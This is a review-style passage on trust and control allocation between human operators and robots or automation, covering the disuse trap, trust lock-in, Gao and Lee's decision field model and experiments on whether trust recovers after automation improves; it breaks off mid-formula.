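# Trust lock-in and the disuse trap when control is divided between people and robots

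## How people and robots divide control, and where trust enters

With many robots, a person can either operate the robot by hand or let it work on its own while watching it or doing something else. Research on human-robot teams examines how control passes between the person and the robot. Much of this research concerns trust, because people tend to hand work only to machines they trust.

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) describes an experiment in which operators guided a small mobile robot from a distance through a maze-like test arena. The operators had a map, a readout of the robot's status and the video from its camera. They could steer the robot directly with a joypad or click on a destination on the screen and let the robot find its own way there, and they could switch between the two during the task. In various circumstances the combination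 outperformed both the joypad alone and autonomous navigation alone.

The robot is in manual mode while the operator steers and in autonomous mode while it drives itself to the chosen point. Autonomy allocation is the rule or choice that decides which mode is active, and in this experiment the operator made that choice. Reliance here means letting the robot drive, a behavior an observer could measure by timing it.

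### Trust, self-confidence and calibration

Trust is harder to observe because it is an attitude. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust between people and on trust in machines, and most later work starts from its account. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust and distrust therefore arise only when an operator depends on the robot for something.

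Calling trust an attitude places it in a sequence that Lee and See borrow from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behavior if circumstances allow. For example, the operator may believe that the robot clips doorways. Trust is the operator's overall evaluation of such beliefs. It shapes the intention to let the robot drive, and reliance is the behavior that can follow. Mathematical models compress most of this into one number, often the success rate that the operator expects of the robot.

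The operator's choice of mode depends on their trust in the robot and on their self-confidence, which is their belief in their ability to do the task by hand. Suppose the robot gets through the maze without a collision in 90 runs out of 100, and the operator manages 80. Someone who knew both figures and cared only about collisions would let the robot drive. But this operator has watched a few bad runs and expects the robot to succeed in only 60. The operator therefore takes over with the joypad, and ten more runs in every hundred end in a collision than if the robot had driven.

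Calibration is the match between trust and what the machine can do. The operator above trusts the robot far less than its capability warrants, which Lee and See call distrust. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust. Suppose a dirty sensor cuts the robot's success rate to 60 percent while the operator still expects 90. An operator who keeps letting it drive gives up twenty successful runs in a hundred.

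In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley call the two mistakes in reliance disuse and misuse. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. For a robot with two modes, disuse can be defined more precisely as leaving the robot unused when it would do the task better, and misuse as relying on it more than its performance warrants. Lee and See give industrial examples of each. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

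Disuse can come from an operator's self-confidence as well as from distrust of the robot. An operator may correctly expect 90 successes from the robot but wrongly expect 95 from driving manually. That operator will drive manually too, and more evidence about the robot will help very little. Lee and See report a similar case from a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, in which people had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, although it copied their behavior and performed exactly as well as they did.

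### Why trust and reliance come apart

An operator whose trust in the robot exceeds their self-confidence may still keep control because the next doorway is so close that clicking on a destination would take longer than driving through, or because there is no time to switch. Conversely, an operator who thinks poorly of the robot may let it drive because they have to answer a radio call and nobody else can take over. Lee and See list effort, time pressure and workload among the factors besides trust that affect reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, similarly point out that people who take advice from AI systems may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly.

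*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

A study of 17 US Army aviators found no link between trust and use of automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had the aviators perform four simulated cockpit tasks at once, with automation they could switch on or off for each task. The automation was 70 percent reliable in some trials and 90 percent in others. Neither the aviators' general propensity to trust technology nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted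 how long they left the automation on. The type of task mattered more, with aviators handing over tracking and resource management more readily than communications or system monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt to switch automation on when their workload was high. They used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability, although more use was associated with better scores.

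Five-minute trials with seventeen people cannot rule out a modest effect of trust, and most of this evidence compares one person with another. An operator who generally trusts machines may use them no more than a skeptical colleague does, but still use a particular robot less after it hits a wall. Studies that follow operators over time find a closer connection between trust and reliance. Lee and See report that a time-series equation from a 1994 study by Lee and Moray accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. These findings suggest that trust affects which mode operators choose, though workload and the task often have stronger effects, and that a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what operators do.

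### Who chooses the mode

In the maze experiment the operator picked the mode, but software can also set the robot's level of autonomy, wholly or in part, and this adjustment need not depend on trust. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* also covers a version in which a program can switch modes by itself, based on a running measure of performance. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), the software infers which object the operator wants from the operator's gaze and the robot arm's motion, and adjusts the robot's autonomy according to how certain that inference is.

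Other designs do use trust. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) considers a person and several robots searching earthquake-damaged buildings for victims. The person is too far away for cameras or skin sensors to give clues about trust, so the software estimates it from time-stamped messages, such as the person asking a robot what it is doing or ordering it to a building. During a practice phase, the software learns how a given person's trust relates to the messages that person sends; someone with more trust may, for example, check on the robots less often. During the mission, it applies Bayes' rule to each new batch of messages to update a probability distribution over the person's trust. The trust level, L_β, is usually the average of that distribution.

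Li and Zhang define the robot's autonomy level by what happens in a conflict. Let α be the probability that the robot follows the person's instruction when the instruction contradicts its own reasoning. The autonomy level is then

L_α = 1 − α.

A robot that always obeys has autonomy zero, and a robot that never gives way has autonomy one. The simplest way to connect the two quantities is to make autonomy proportional to trust:

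L_α ∝ L_β.

If the constant of proportionality is one and the trust level is 0.2, the robot gives way in 80 percent of conflicts. Li and Zhang call this passive matching intuitive, since people tend to accept more autonomy from robots they trust more. Their own scenario shows the drawback, because one of the buildings has a gas leak that could explode and only the robots can sense it. With trust at 0.2, a robot that has found the leak and is ordered elsewhere would obey four times out of five.

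Li and Zhang warn that purely reactive adjustment may fail to take full advantage of the robot's capabilities, and that low trust may lead to disuse or micromanagement that hurts the task and adds to everyone's workload. They keep the proportional rule for periods when trust is stable, and have the robots work to build or repair trust at the start of a mission and after trust has broken down. In a simulated mission with 16 students, this strategy raised the success rate to almost 100 percent and cut the number of commands, compared with robots that kept one fixed autonomy level based on the trust each student had reported beforehand. The study did not test robots that matched trust passively from moment to moment, so the warning about that rule rests more on argument than on measurement.

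In *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) propose that members of a mixed team keep running trust scores for one another, based on capability, predictability and integrity. If the most suitable teammate for a job has a low score, they think it might be preferable to give the job to the next most suitable one, provided that teammate is also likely to stay within moral, ethical and legal limits. This is sensible for a single job, even if it means passing over a capable machine, because a team that does not trust one of its members may work badly with it. Over repeated jobs, though, if a teammate can raise its score only by working and its low score keeps it from being given work, the score stays low.

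Recent proposals go further than matching and would adapt the robot to influence the person's trust. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted trust models to 51 people who supervised an autonomous robotic system. The models fell into three groups, and about a third of participants showed a pattern labeled pessimistic. The planned next step is an on-board estimator that would track the supervisor's trust and adjust the robot to guide that trust toward an appropriate level. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) outlines a similar framework in which a team measures proxies for trust during the mission and adapts the robot's behavior and autonomy to keep trust sufficient for the work.

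### The loop from trust to mode and back

Trust and control mode form a feedback loop, whether the operator or the software picks the mode. Trust influences which mode is active, and the mode affects what the operator sees. In autonomous mode that includes how the robot navigates, while in manual mode it is mostly the operator's own driving. What the operator sees then changes their trust, which influences the next choice of mode.

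Lee and See described this closed loop in 2004 and pointed out that it can preserve trust or distrust. People are unlikely to use a system they do not trust, so they may have little information about what it can do, and their trust is unlikely to grow. When people highly trust a machine, they may monitor it less often, so trust "may continue to grow even if occasional faults occur." For both cases, Lee and See draw on experiments that Muir and Moray published in 1996.

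The loop can also magnify small differences in trust. Lee and See imagine two operators of the same machine whose initial trust differs just enough that one engages the automation while the other works by hand. The first operator's trust may then rise substantially with use, whereas the second's might decline.

Lee and See rightly qualify all of this with "may" and "might," because the loop can be broken. An overloaded operator may hand control to a robot they distrust and see it do well. Operators also hear about robots from colleagues. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. So even false information from outside the loop can change how people respond.

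When such leaks are too small, the loop can settle into either of two bad states, both called trust lock-in. In the disuse trap, a capable robot stays in manual mode, while in overtrust lock-in, a failing robot stays in autonomous mode.

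## How distrust keeps a capable robot in manual mode

The disuse trap follows from three premises:

1. An operator who trusts the robot too little works in manual mode.
2. In manual mode, the operator does not see how well the robot would have done.
3. Without new evidence about the robot, the operator's trust in it does not rise.

If all three hold, a robot that is capable, or that becomes capable later, stays unused.

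An operator can fall into the disuse trap without making a mistake. If a dirty sensor cuts the maze robot's success rate to 60 percent, an operator who succeeds 80 percent of the time is right to take the joypad. If a technician then cleans the sensor, the robot could succeed 90 percent of the time again. The operator's opinion of the robot is now out of date, but steering by hand gives them no reason to revise it.

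### When distrustful operators still use the robot

Whether an operator trusts a robot too little to use it depends on their self-confidence. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites two earlier experiments in which people used automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and worked by hand when it did not. An operator who distrusts the robot but trusts their own driving even less will let the robot drive. Lee and See describe a study in which a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where self-confidence was high, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

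People can also use automation despite low trust. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had 16 people drive through a simulated city in a car whose automation never failed, with construction zones that made some stretches harder. In their model, a driver uses the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below one, or mental workload is above one. Any one of these conditions is enough. When they fitted the model to each driver, trust crossed its threshold for nine of the sixteen, while for three others only perceived risk did. Workload made a difference for one driver, which Jeevanandam and Jain attribute to the lack of a second task. The fitted models reproduced drivers' choices at least 80 percent of the time for 13 people.

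If the model is right, a driver who distrusts the automation may still switch it on when the road looks safe, and may then see it do well. The first premise holds over a long period only if the operator is fairly confident, not too busy, and worried enough about what the robot might do.

That combination is common enough to make the trap a serious concern, and the link between belief and use also appears outside vehicles. In controlled simulations of people delegating tasks to language models, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that belief in the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of delegation. According to the study, users whose early experience lowers this belief may avoid delegating even tasks the model does well.

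### Mode-dependent and mode-independent automation

Manual mode hides the robot's performance if the automation is mode-dependent, meaning that operators can observe how it performs only while they are using it. If the automation is mode-independent, they can observe its performance even in manual mode. Gao and Lee (2006) draw this distinction in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*.

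Radar is mode-independent because an air traffic controller can always see how it is working, even when they don't accept its information. A photocopier's automatic sorter is mode-dependent because someone who sorts the pages by hand doesn't learn whether the machine would have sorted them correctly.

In general, automation that gathers information is mode-independent and automation that carries out actions is mode-dependent. A robot that drives itself is therefore mode-dependent, like the photocopier. Some automation falls between the two. If the maze robot's software drew its intended route on the screen while the operator steered, the operator could judge the route but not how well the robot would have followed it.

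An experiment on trust between people shows how much this difference can matter. In *Why So Cynical?*, published in *Psychological Science*, participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each of them in an economic game. They underestimated how trustworthy these people were, even when they were paid to be accurate. Some participants received feedback about every person, some only about the people they trusted, and some received none. Those who received feedback about every person were less cynical than either of the other groups.

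The explanation also applies to robots. An operator who overrates a robot will use it, see it fail and correct the mistake, but one who underrates it will not use it and so will not find out. Even if operators' initial opinions are right on average, the mistakes that survive will mostly be pessimistic. The experiment studied judgments of many strangers, not repeated use of one machine, so it supports the reasoning behind the second premise but doesn't show how strong the effect is for robots.

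### What can raise trust without use

The third premise is plausible because trust responds to what people observe. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found that people's trust rose after an automation success and fell after a failure. A success raised trust more when the person had failed at the same task. Operators in manual mode don't see this combination. If they clip a doorway, they see their own failure but not the clean run the robot would have made.

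Trust is also easy to lose. In the two experiments in Muir and Moray's *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process*, any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced operators' trust, even if it didn't affect the system's overall performance. A harmless mistake might therefore be enough to start the disuse trap.

The premise fails if the operator gets evidence from somewhere else. Colleagues may praise the robot, or the operator may see it do well at another job, although how much the latter helps is uncertain. Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. If favorable impressions spread in the same way, good performance by the robot's obstacle detector might improve an operator's opinion of its steering, but good performance by the camera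 software might not. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* also found that beliefs about an AI system carried over unevenly between tasks.

The operator may also hand control back to the robot even if their trust in it has not changed. If they keep hitting walls in manual mode, their self-confidence may fall below even their low trust in the robot.

### Gao and Lee's model

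Gao and Lee wrote equations for the whole loop. They started from decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a person's preference between two options builds up over time and becomes a choice when it crosses a threshold. The original theory deals with single decisions, and they extended it to a series of decisions in which each choice affects what the person learns before the next.

The model begins with beliefs. Let C_A be the true capability of the automation and B_A(n) the operator's belief about it at step n. If the operator can see the automation's performance, the belief moves toward the truth:

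B_A(n) = B_A(n−1) + (1/b₁) × [C_A(n−1) − B_A(n−1)].

If the operator cannot see it, the belief moves back toward its starting value, B_A(0):

B_A(n) = B_A(n−1) + (1/b₀) × [B_A(0) − B_A(n−1)].

The number b₁ depends on the interface. When b₁ is 1, the operator learns the true capability in one step, and when it is 10, each step closes a tenth of the gap between belief and true capability. The number b₀ sets how fast an unobserved belief returns to its initial value. A second pair of equations of the same form gives B_M, the operator's belief about their own manual capability, C_M.

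For mode-independent automation, the first equation always applies. For mode-dependent automation, the operator's choice of mode determines which equation applies. This is how the model incorporates the second premise.

Trust, T, then follows belief with some delay:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B_A(n) + ε(n).

Here s is a number between 0 and 1, and ε is random variation from other influences, such as shifts in attention. Gao and Lee set s to 0.5, so that apart from the random term, trust moves halfway toward the current belief at each step. Self-confidence, SC, follows B_M in the same way. The operator's preference for automation is the difference between the two:

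P(n) = T(n) − SC(n).

The last step turns preference, P, into a choice of mode. An operator using the automation switches to manual control when P falls below −θ, and an operator in manual control switches to the automation when P rises above θ. Between these values, operators stay in their current mode. Gao and Lee found that a θ of about 0.27 suited their data. An operator in manual mode whose trust exceeds their self-confidence by 0.2 will therefore continue to work by hand, while an operator with the same trust and self-confidence who is already using the automation may continue to use it. This matters for whether the same robot can settle in either mode.

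### How well the model fits

The data came from an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. They tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recycling it, and could control the plant by hand or leave it to the automation. Each person completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. Some trials had faults in the automatic control and others in the manual control, and the faults grew larger as the trials went on. The experiment also varied the interface, with some operators hearing continuous sound linked to the state of the plant and others hearing unrelated noise.

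Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of these trials and compared how much time real and simulated operators spent in automatic mode. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in the four experimental conditions. This fit depended on the threshold. Real operators usually spent a whole trial in one mode. With a threshold of zero, simulated operators switched modes repeatedly within trials, and the model accounted for only 6 percent of the variance in the condition Gao and Lee used for illustration. With a threshold of 0.7, simulated operators never abandoned their first choice, and the model accounted for 4 percent.

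This is good evidence that trust, self-confidence and a reluctance to switch can together describe how people use automation. But it doesn't test the disuse trap, because every trial began in automatic mode, so operators could see how the automation was doing each time before taking over. Gao and Lee therefore treated the automation as mode-independent, so in the fitted model the equation for unobserved belief applied only to manual control, which operators could judge only by taking over.

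In one version of their model, Gao and Lee gave simulated operators a low initial belief in the automation (0.2) and a high one in manual control (1). The model still accounted for 75 percent of the variance, compared with 77 percent when both beliefs started at 1. When they reversed the bias, the figure dropped to 29 percent. Each trial corrected a poor first impression of the automation, but operators who stayed with the automation had no chance to correct a poor first impression of manual control. The real operators did not behave as if they had started with that bias, but the simulation shows that the trap could in principle work in the other direction too.

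### A simulated recovery

Gao and Lee ran a separate simulation of automation that recovers from faults. Manual capability stayed constant, while the automation began better than manual control, became worse during a period of faults, and then returned to normal. The interface was perfectly transparent (b₁ = 1), and operators could always judge their own manual capability. The simulation compared mode-independent with mode-dependent automation, which differed only in whether operators in manual mode could see how the automation was performing.

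During the faults, reliance on mode-independent and mode-dependent automation fell in the same way. After the repair, operators of both kinds at first tended to stay in manual mode, because trust takes time to change. Reliance then returned among operators of mode-independent automation, who could see that it was working again, but not among operators of mode-dependent automation, who could not. Gao and Lee suggest this difference may help explain why trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's experiment with an automated pump, while people in some other studies went back to repaired automation without delay.

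The simulation shows that the trap's premises can produce lasting disuse when most of its settings come from real operators' behavior. But it cannot show that people satisfy those premises, because Gao and Lee built them into the equations. Not all later models include them. Jeevanandam and Jain, for example, assume that trust changes in the same way whether the automation is on or off, so their model cannot produce this form of the trap. They leave the alternative assumption to future work.

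### How first impressions can end or deepen the trap

The equation for unobserved belief implies that the operator's belief returns to its starting value while they work by hand, whatever the robot's true capability is.

Suppose capability runs from 0 to 1, and the operator knows their own capability is 0.6. At first, they correctly believe that the robot's is 0.9. A fault reduces it to 0.3, the operator's trust and belief fall to about 0.3, and they take over. A technician then restores the robot to 0.9. With a threshold of 0.27, the operator will switch back once their trust exceeds 0.87.

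If the operator can watch the robot's performance while working by hand, and b₁ is 1, their belief returns to 0.9 immediately. Ignoring random variation, their trust passes 0.87 on the fifth step. If they cannot watch it, their belief only drifts back toward its starting value. Gao and Lee set b₀ to 50, which closes 2 percent of the gap at each step, so trust takes about 150 steps to pass 0.87. The trap then ends, but the operator would go back to the robot after the same 150 steps if it were still broken, because they have not learned about the repair.

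If the operator's first impression was 0.8, their belief drifts up toward 0.8 and their preference levels off at 0.2. This is below the threshold, so only random variation can make them switch. If their first impression was 0.2, perhaps because of a bad experience with another robot, their belief falls from 0.3 to 0.2 while they work by hand. They become less likely to switch back, even though nothing new has happened. In general, drift alone returns the operator to the robot only if their first impression exceeds their manual capability by more than the threshold.

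Random variation in trust makes escape from the trap more likely than this calculation suggests. A chance rise in trust can lead the operator to try the robot, and if the interface is clear, they will quickly learn that it works. After a poor first impression, the rise has to be larger, so it happens less often.

First impressions of automation are often good. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which people were about to judge 200 pictures with help from either a computer program or another person's answers. They expected the program to make about 14 errors and the person about 46. If trust drifts back to its starting value when operators aren't observing the robot, many of them should eventually give a distrusted robot another chance.

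There is little evidence that an operator's belief about a mode they aren't using returns to their first impression. Gao and Lee tried values of b₀ that made this belief return at once, return slowly or hardly move. The slow return improved the fit by 5 percent in one of the four conditions and not at all in the other three, and the improvement concerned beliefs about manual control, not the robot. If an operator's belief about the robot stays where it was when they stopped using it, a favorable first impression will not lead them to use it again.

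### Other reasons for leaving a robot unused

An operator may be right to leave a robot idle and work by hand, for example when the robot's sensor is dirty. This becomes disuse only if the operator keeps working by hand after the sensor has been cleaned. The operator behaves the same way in both cases, so an observer cannot identify the trap without an independent measure of what the robot can do.

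The causes of disuse vary. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three kinds of error. An operator may not recognize that both automatic and manual control are available, may misjudge the value of one or the other, or may knowingly choose the worse one. The disuse trap is a case of misjudgment that the operator's own choice keeps in place.

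High self-confidence can lead people to wrongly rely on themselves even when they can see how well the automation performs. Dzindolet and colleagues report experiments in which students saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. After each decision, they saw an automated detector's answer. At the end, they could earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten randomly chosen photographs, and they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Among students who learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81 percent still chose their own answers.

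Disuse occurred even though these students had seen the detector's answers all along, which made the second premise of the trap false for them. Dzindolet and colleagues think people overestimate their own ability. In one experiment, nearly a quarter of participants said they trusted the detector less than themselves. Some wrote that it seemed fairer for their reward to depend on their own work, which is closer to knowingly choosing the worse option. In a later experiment, feedback about the detector's superior performance did reduce disuse.

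Habit can also keep operators in manual mode. Dzindolet and colleagues note that operators in Lee and Moray's experiments rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session after choosing one, even after failures. The effort of switching can also discourage a change. In Gao and Lee's model, both habit and effort would appear as a high threshold, whereas the trap comes from missing information. Seeing the robot succeed while they work by hand should therefore lead trapped operators to use it again, but may do little for those who stay in manual mode out of habit.

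## Experiments on whether trust returns when automation improves

If operators stay in manual mode because they lack information, their trust should recover only after a repair they can see. Experimenters have rarely compared visible and hidden repairs directly, but several have varied how well an automated system worked or observed whether people kept using one that had failed. In each case, it matters whether trust stayed low, whether use also stayed low, and whether people could see what the automation would have done while they weren't using it.

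### The pasteurization plant and the slalom course

In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray introduced faults into a simulated pasteurization plant that people ran by hand or with automatic controllers. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports that a fault continued to affect operators' trust for several trials. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, says that trust reached its lowest point only after six trials with continual faults, then gradually rose although the faults continued. Small faults had little effect on trust, but it was slow to recover from large ones.

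If trust rose while a pump was still faulty, better performance cannot have been the cause. Operators may have learned what to expect from the fault. Lewis and colleagues cite other experiments in which faults that people knew about beforehand did not necessarily reduce their trust.

Trust did not fully return to its earlier level when the pump controller improved. Operators also used manual control more often as their trust fell. Gao and Lee's simulation suggests that missing evidence held trust down, but this is hard to tell because Lee and Moray did not compare hidden performance with visible performance.

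Distrust also worked against the trap, because operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it. Lee found this in the last of the four experiments in his dissertation, and Muir and Moray found the same inverse relationship between trust and monitoring. A suspicious operator who leaves the controller running will therefore collect plenty of evidence about it. The trap occurs only if the operator switches the controller off. Muir and Moray's operators did that too, preferring manual control when they distrusted the automation.

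In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had participants take a mobile robot through a slalom course while doing other tasks. Participants could use an autonomous mode or a shared mode, in which they drove with some safety guarding from the robot. The researchers made the robot turn the wrong way more often during one stretch near the start, middle or end of a run.

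Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, report that people took longer to return to autonomy once reliability had improved than they had taken to switch away from it. But they also write in their summary that people switched *to* autonomy when the robot's assistance became unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with a robot that failed in autonomous mode. The delay in switching back is therefore clearer than which mode people were slow to return to.

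If operators were slow to go back to autonomy, this may be partly because they lacked evidence of how it would perform. Someone driving in shared mode chooses which side of a gate to pass and probably doesn't see which side the robot would have chosen. Caution could also explain any delay, since Lewis and colleagues report that people whose trust has fallen take longer to re-engage automation when the risk is high. The operators did go back, but Desai and colleagues had deliberately made the workload heavy so that people would need the autonomous mode to finish in time. This gave operators a reason to try it again even if they still distrusted it.

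In this experiment, low trust did not reliably mean low use. After each wrong turn, a spoken message told participants how many wrong turns there had been and what they had cost. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues found that, among participants who changed mode after such a warning, those who had heard more warnings before switching trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more time in full autonomy (0.42). They suspect that people who face repeated failures cannot tell the robot's mistakes from their own and accept the easier way of controlling it. Only 39 of 400 mode switches followed a warning, so the result concerns a small part of operators' behavior.

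Yanco, in *Designing Robots for Humans*, summarizes a later experiment by the same team in which feedback helped operators allocate control better but did not change their trust. The feedback also increased their workload.

Chiou and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 operators of a simulated robot. Trust rose over five trials, especially among the ten operators whose software could also switch modes, even though sensor noise disrupted the autonomous mode once per trial. The robot did not improve, so growing familiarity is the more likely reason trust rose.

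In a smaller experiment, *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2012) had 12 people drive a robot through mazes while a tablet on the robot recommended directions. The advice was good in the first run, poor in the next two and good again in the last. Trust fell and then recovered, although nobody gave another rating of 10 out of 10, as several people had at the start. Participants ignored only 38 of 514 directions, so most of them never really stopped using the advice. The disuse trap account predicts this recovery when people can still see what the automation does, but with 12 participants even the initial fall in trust was not statistically significant.

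### The Dalhousie experiments

A larger study poses a problem for the trap, because trust did not return even though people could always see the automation's output. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) at Dalhousie University in Canada asked 98 people to act as geologists judging soil samples by color. On each trial, an automated aid recommended "blue" or "orange." Participants then saw a picture of blue and orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49, for 1.2 seconds and chose the dominant color with the recommendation still on the screen. They never learned whether they or the aid had been right.

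Each person completed 300 trials in six blocks of 50 and rated their trust in the aid every ten trials. The aid's reliability rose by ten points per block, from 50 to 100 percent, for 53 people and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other 45. The instructions said that the aid's accuracy could vary with the location and announced a new location before each block, so participants had a recurring reason to reconsider their opinion of the aid.

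Trust fell in both groups. Among people whose aid got worse, trust rose slightly at first and then declined, roughly as one would expect. Among people whose aid improved, trust declined steadily and did not rise even in the last block, when the aid made no mistakes.

The initial distrust was reasonable, because an aid that is right half the time on a choice between two colors is no better than a coin toss. The mistake was keeping the same low opinion of the aid after it had improved.

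In a second experiment, 49 new participants started with an aid that was 70 percent reliable. It improved to 80, 90 and then 100 percent, where it stayed for the last three blocks. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then leveled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that automation should be about 70 percent reliable before people start using it, though they expect the figure to vary with the application.

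The trust ratings are a poor guide to whether people used the advice. In the first experiment, participants' accuracy rose as the aid improved and fell as it got worse, so practice alone cannot explain the rise. Participants who said they distrusted the improving aid probably still followed it on some trials, perhaps when they were unsure of the color. The experiment did not measure this directly, because participants gave only one answer per trial, after they had seen the recommendation.

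In the second experiment, participants reported more trust in the aid as it improved, but their accuracy stayed between 80 and 85 percent. The aid's advice was always correct during the last three blocks, so every error in them meant that a participant had rejected it.

The first experiment therefore shows lasting distrust without clear disuse. The aid's advice was never hidden, so missing information can be at most part of the explanation.

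### Why trust kept falling

On a Dalhousie University blog, the laboratory suggests that people learned early that the aid's advice wasn't worth considering, and then became less and less likely to assess it. Without feedback, they would not have known that it was improving.

If this is right, something like the disuse trap can occur even when automation is mode-independent. A recommendation on a screen is evidence about the aid only if the person compares it with the picture, so a distrustful person who doesn't compare them learns as little as an operator who has switched the robot off.

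The rise in accuracy makes it unlikely that people ignored the aid completely, because they would not then have benefited when it improved. But they may have consulted its advice when they were unsure without keeping track of how good it was. The plant operators' closer monitoring of distrusted automation does not necessarily contradict this explanation, because a faulty controller left running could disrupt the plant, whereas participants at Dalhousie could disregard bad advice without consequence.

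Participants may also have been unable to detect the change. Suppose the aid is right with probability p, the participant's own impression of the picture is right with probability q, and the two are independent. They then agree with probability

A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If q is 0.75, agreement rises from 50 percent with a useless aid to 75 percent with a perfect one. Each ten-point improvement in the aid's accuracy raises agreement by only 5 points. Over a block of 50 trials, the agreement rate typically varies by 6 or 7 points by chance, so a participant could easily miss an improvement of that size. They could notice the full 25-point rise only if they remembered how often they had agreed with the aid 200 trials earlier.

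The formula may also explain why Rittenberg and colleagues found that the aid's reliability influenced trust more when participants were more confident in themselves. If their confidence was justified, q was higher, and they could learn more about the aid from whether it agreed with them. With q at 0.9, each ten-point improvement in the aid's reliability would raise the agreement rate by 8 points. Rittenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that confident participants may have felt better able to assess the aid.

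Robots pose a similar problem. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes*, a 2024 virtual-reality study, found that people's observations of changes in a robot's reliability differed from what would be expected from the underlying probabilities.

But difficulty in detecting the change cannot explain why the two Dalhousie experiments turned out differently. Both groups with an improving aid worked through blocks at 70, 80, 90 and then 100 percent, so the improvement should have been about equally hard to detect. Yet trust fell during these blocks among people who had already spent 100 trials with the aid at 50 and 60 percent, and rose among people who had not. However, Rittenberg and colleagues recruited the second group separately, which weakens the comparison. In its first block, that group also trusted its aid less than the first group had trusted a less reliable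 aid, so its ratings had more room to rise.

The remaining explanation is that early distrust persists even when people notice later successes. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes an experiment in which people who saw a robot make an error kept rating its reliability lower even when it made no more errors, though their ratings slowly improved. They could see the robot throughout, so the lower ratings were not caused by its later performance being hidden from them.

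Repeated failures may do more lasting damage. In a World Economic Forum article (2023), Esterwood and Robert report that trust did not fully recover after a robot had violated it three times, despite an attempt to repair it each time. Esterwood adds that a robot able to do better after a mistake may not get the chance. This is the disuse trap, but their finding suggests that trust might stay below its original level even if the robot did get the chance.

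The Dalhousie result most plausibly means that a bad start lowered trust and also made people less inclined to look for reasons to revise it. Telling participants after every trial whether the aid had been right would help separate these effects. If trust still declined, neither inattention nor the difficulty of detecting the change would be a good explanation.

### Delegation to AI systems

A 2026 experiment gave participants this kind of feedback, although its AI did not improve within a task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images, with ten trials of each task in varying order. On each trial they could answer themselves or delegate to a simulated AI, which was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on images. They then saw the correct answer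 and the AI's answer, even if they had not delegated.

Pessimism still carried over from one task to the next. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points lower than others' at the end of one task tended to start the next with an estimate three or four points lower. Someone who had just watched the AI fail at grammar would therefore tend to underestimate it at the start of the image task.

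Within a task, beliefs moved toward the AI's true accuracy, but slowly. Suppose a person expects the AI to be right with probability m and gives this expectation the weight of n₀ earlier observations. After the first answer, Bayes' rule says the belief should change by

Δb = (f − m) / (n₀ + 1),

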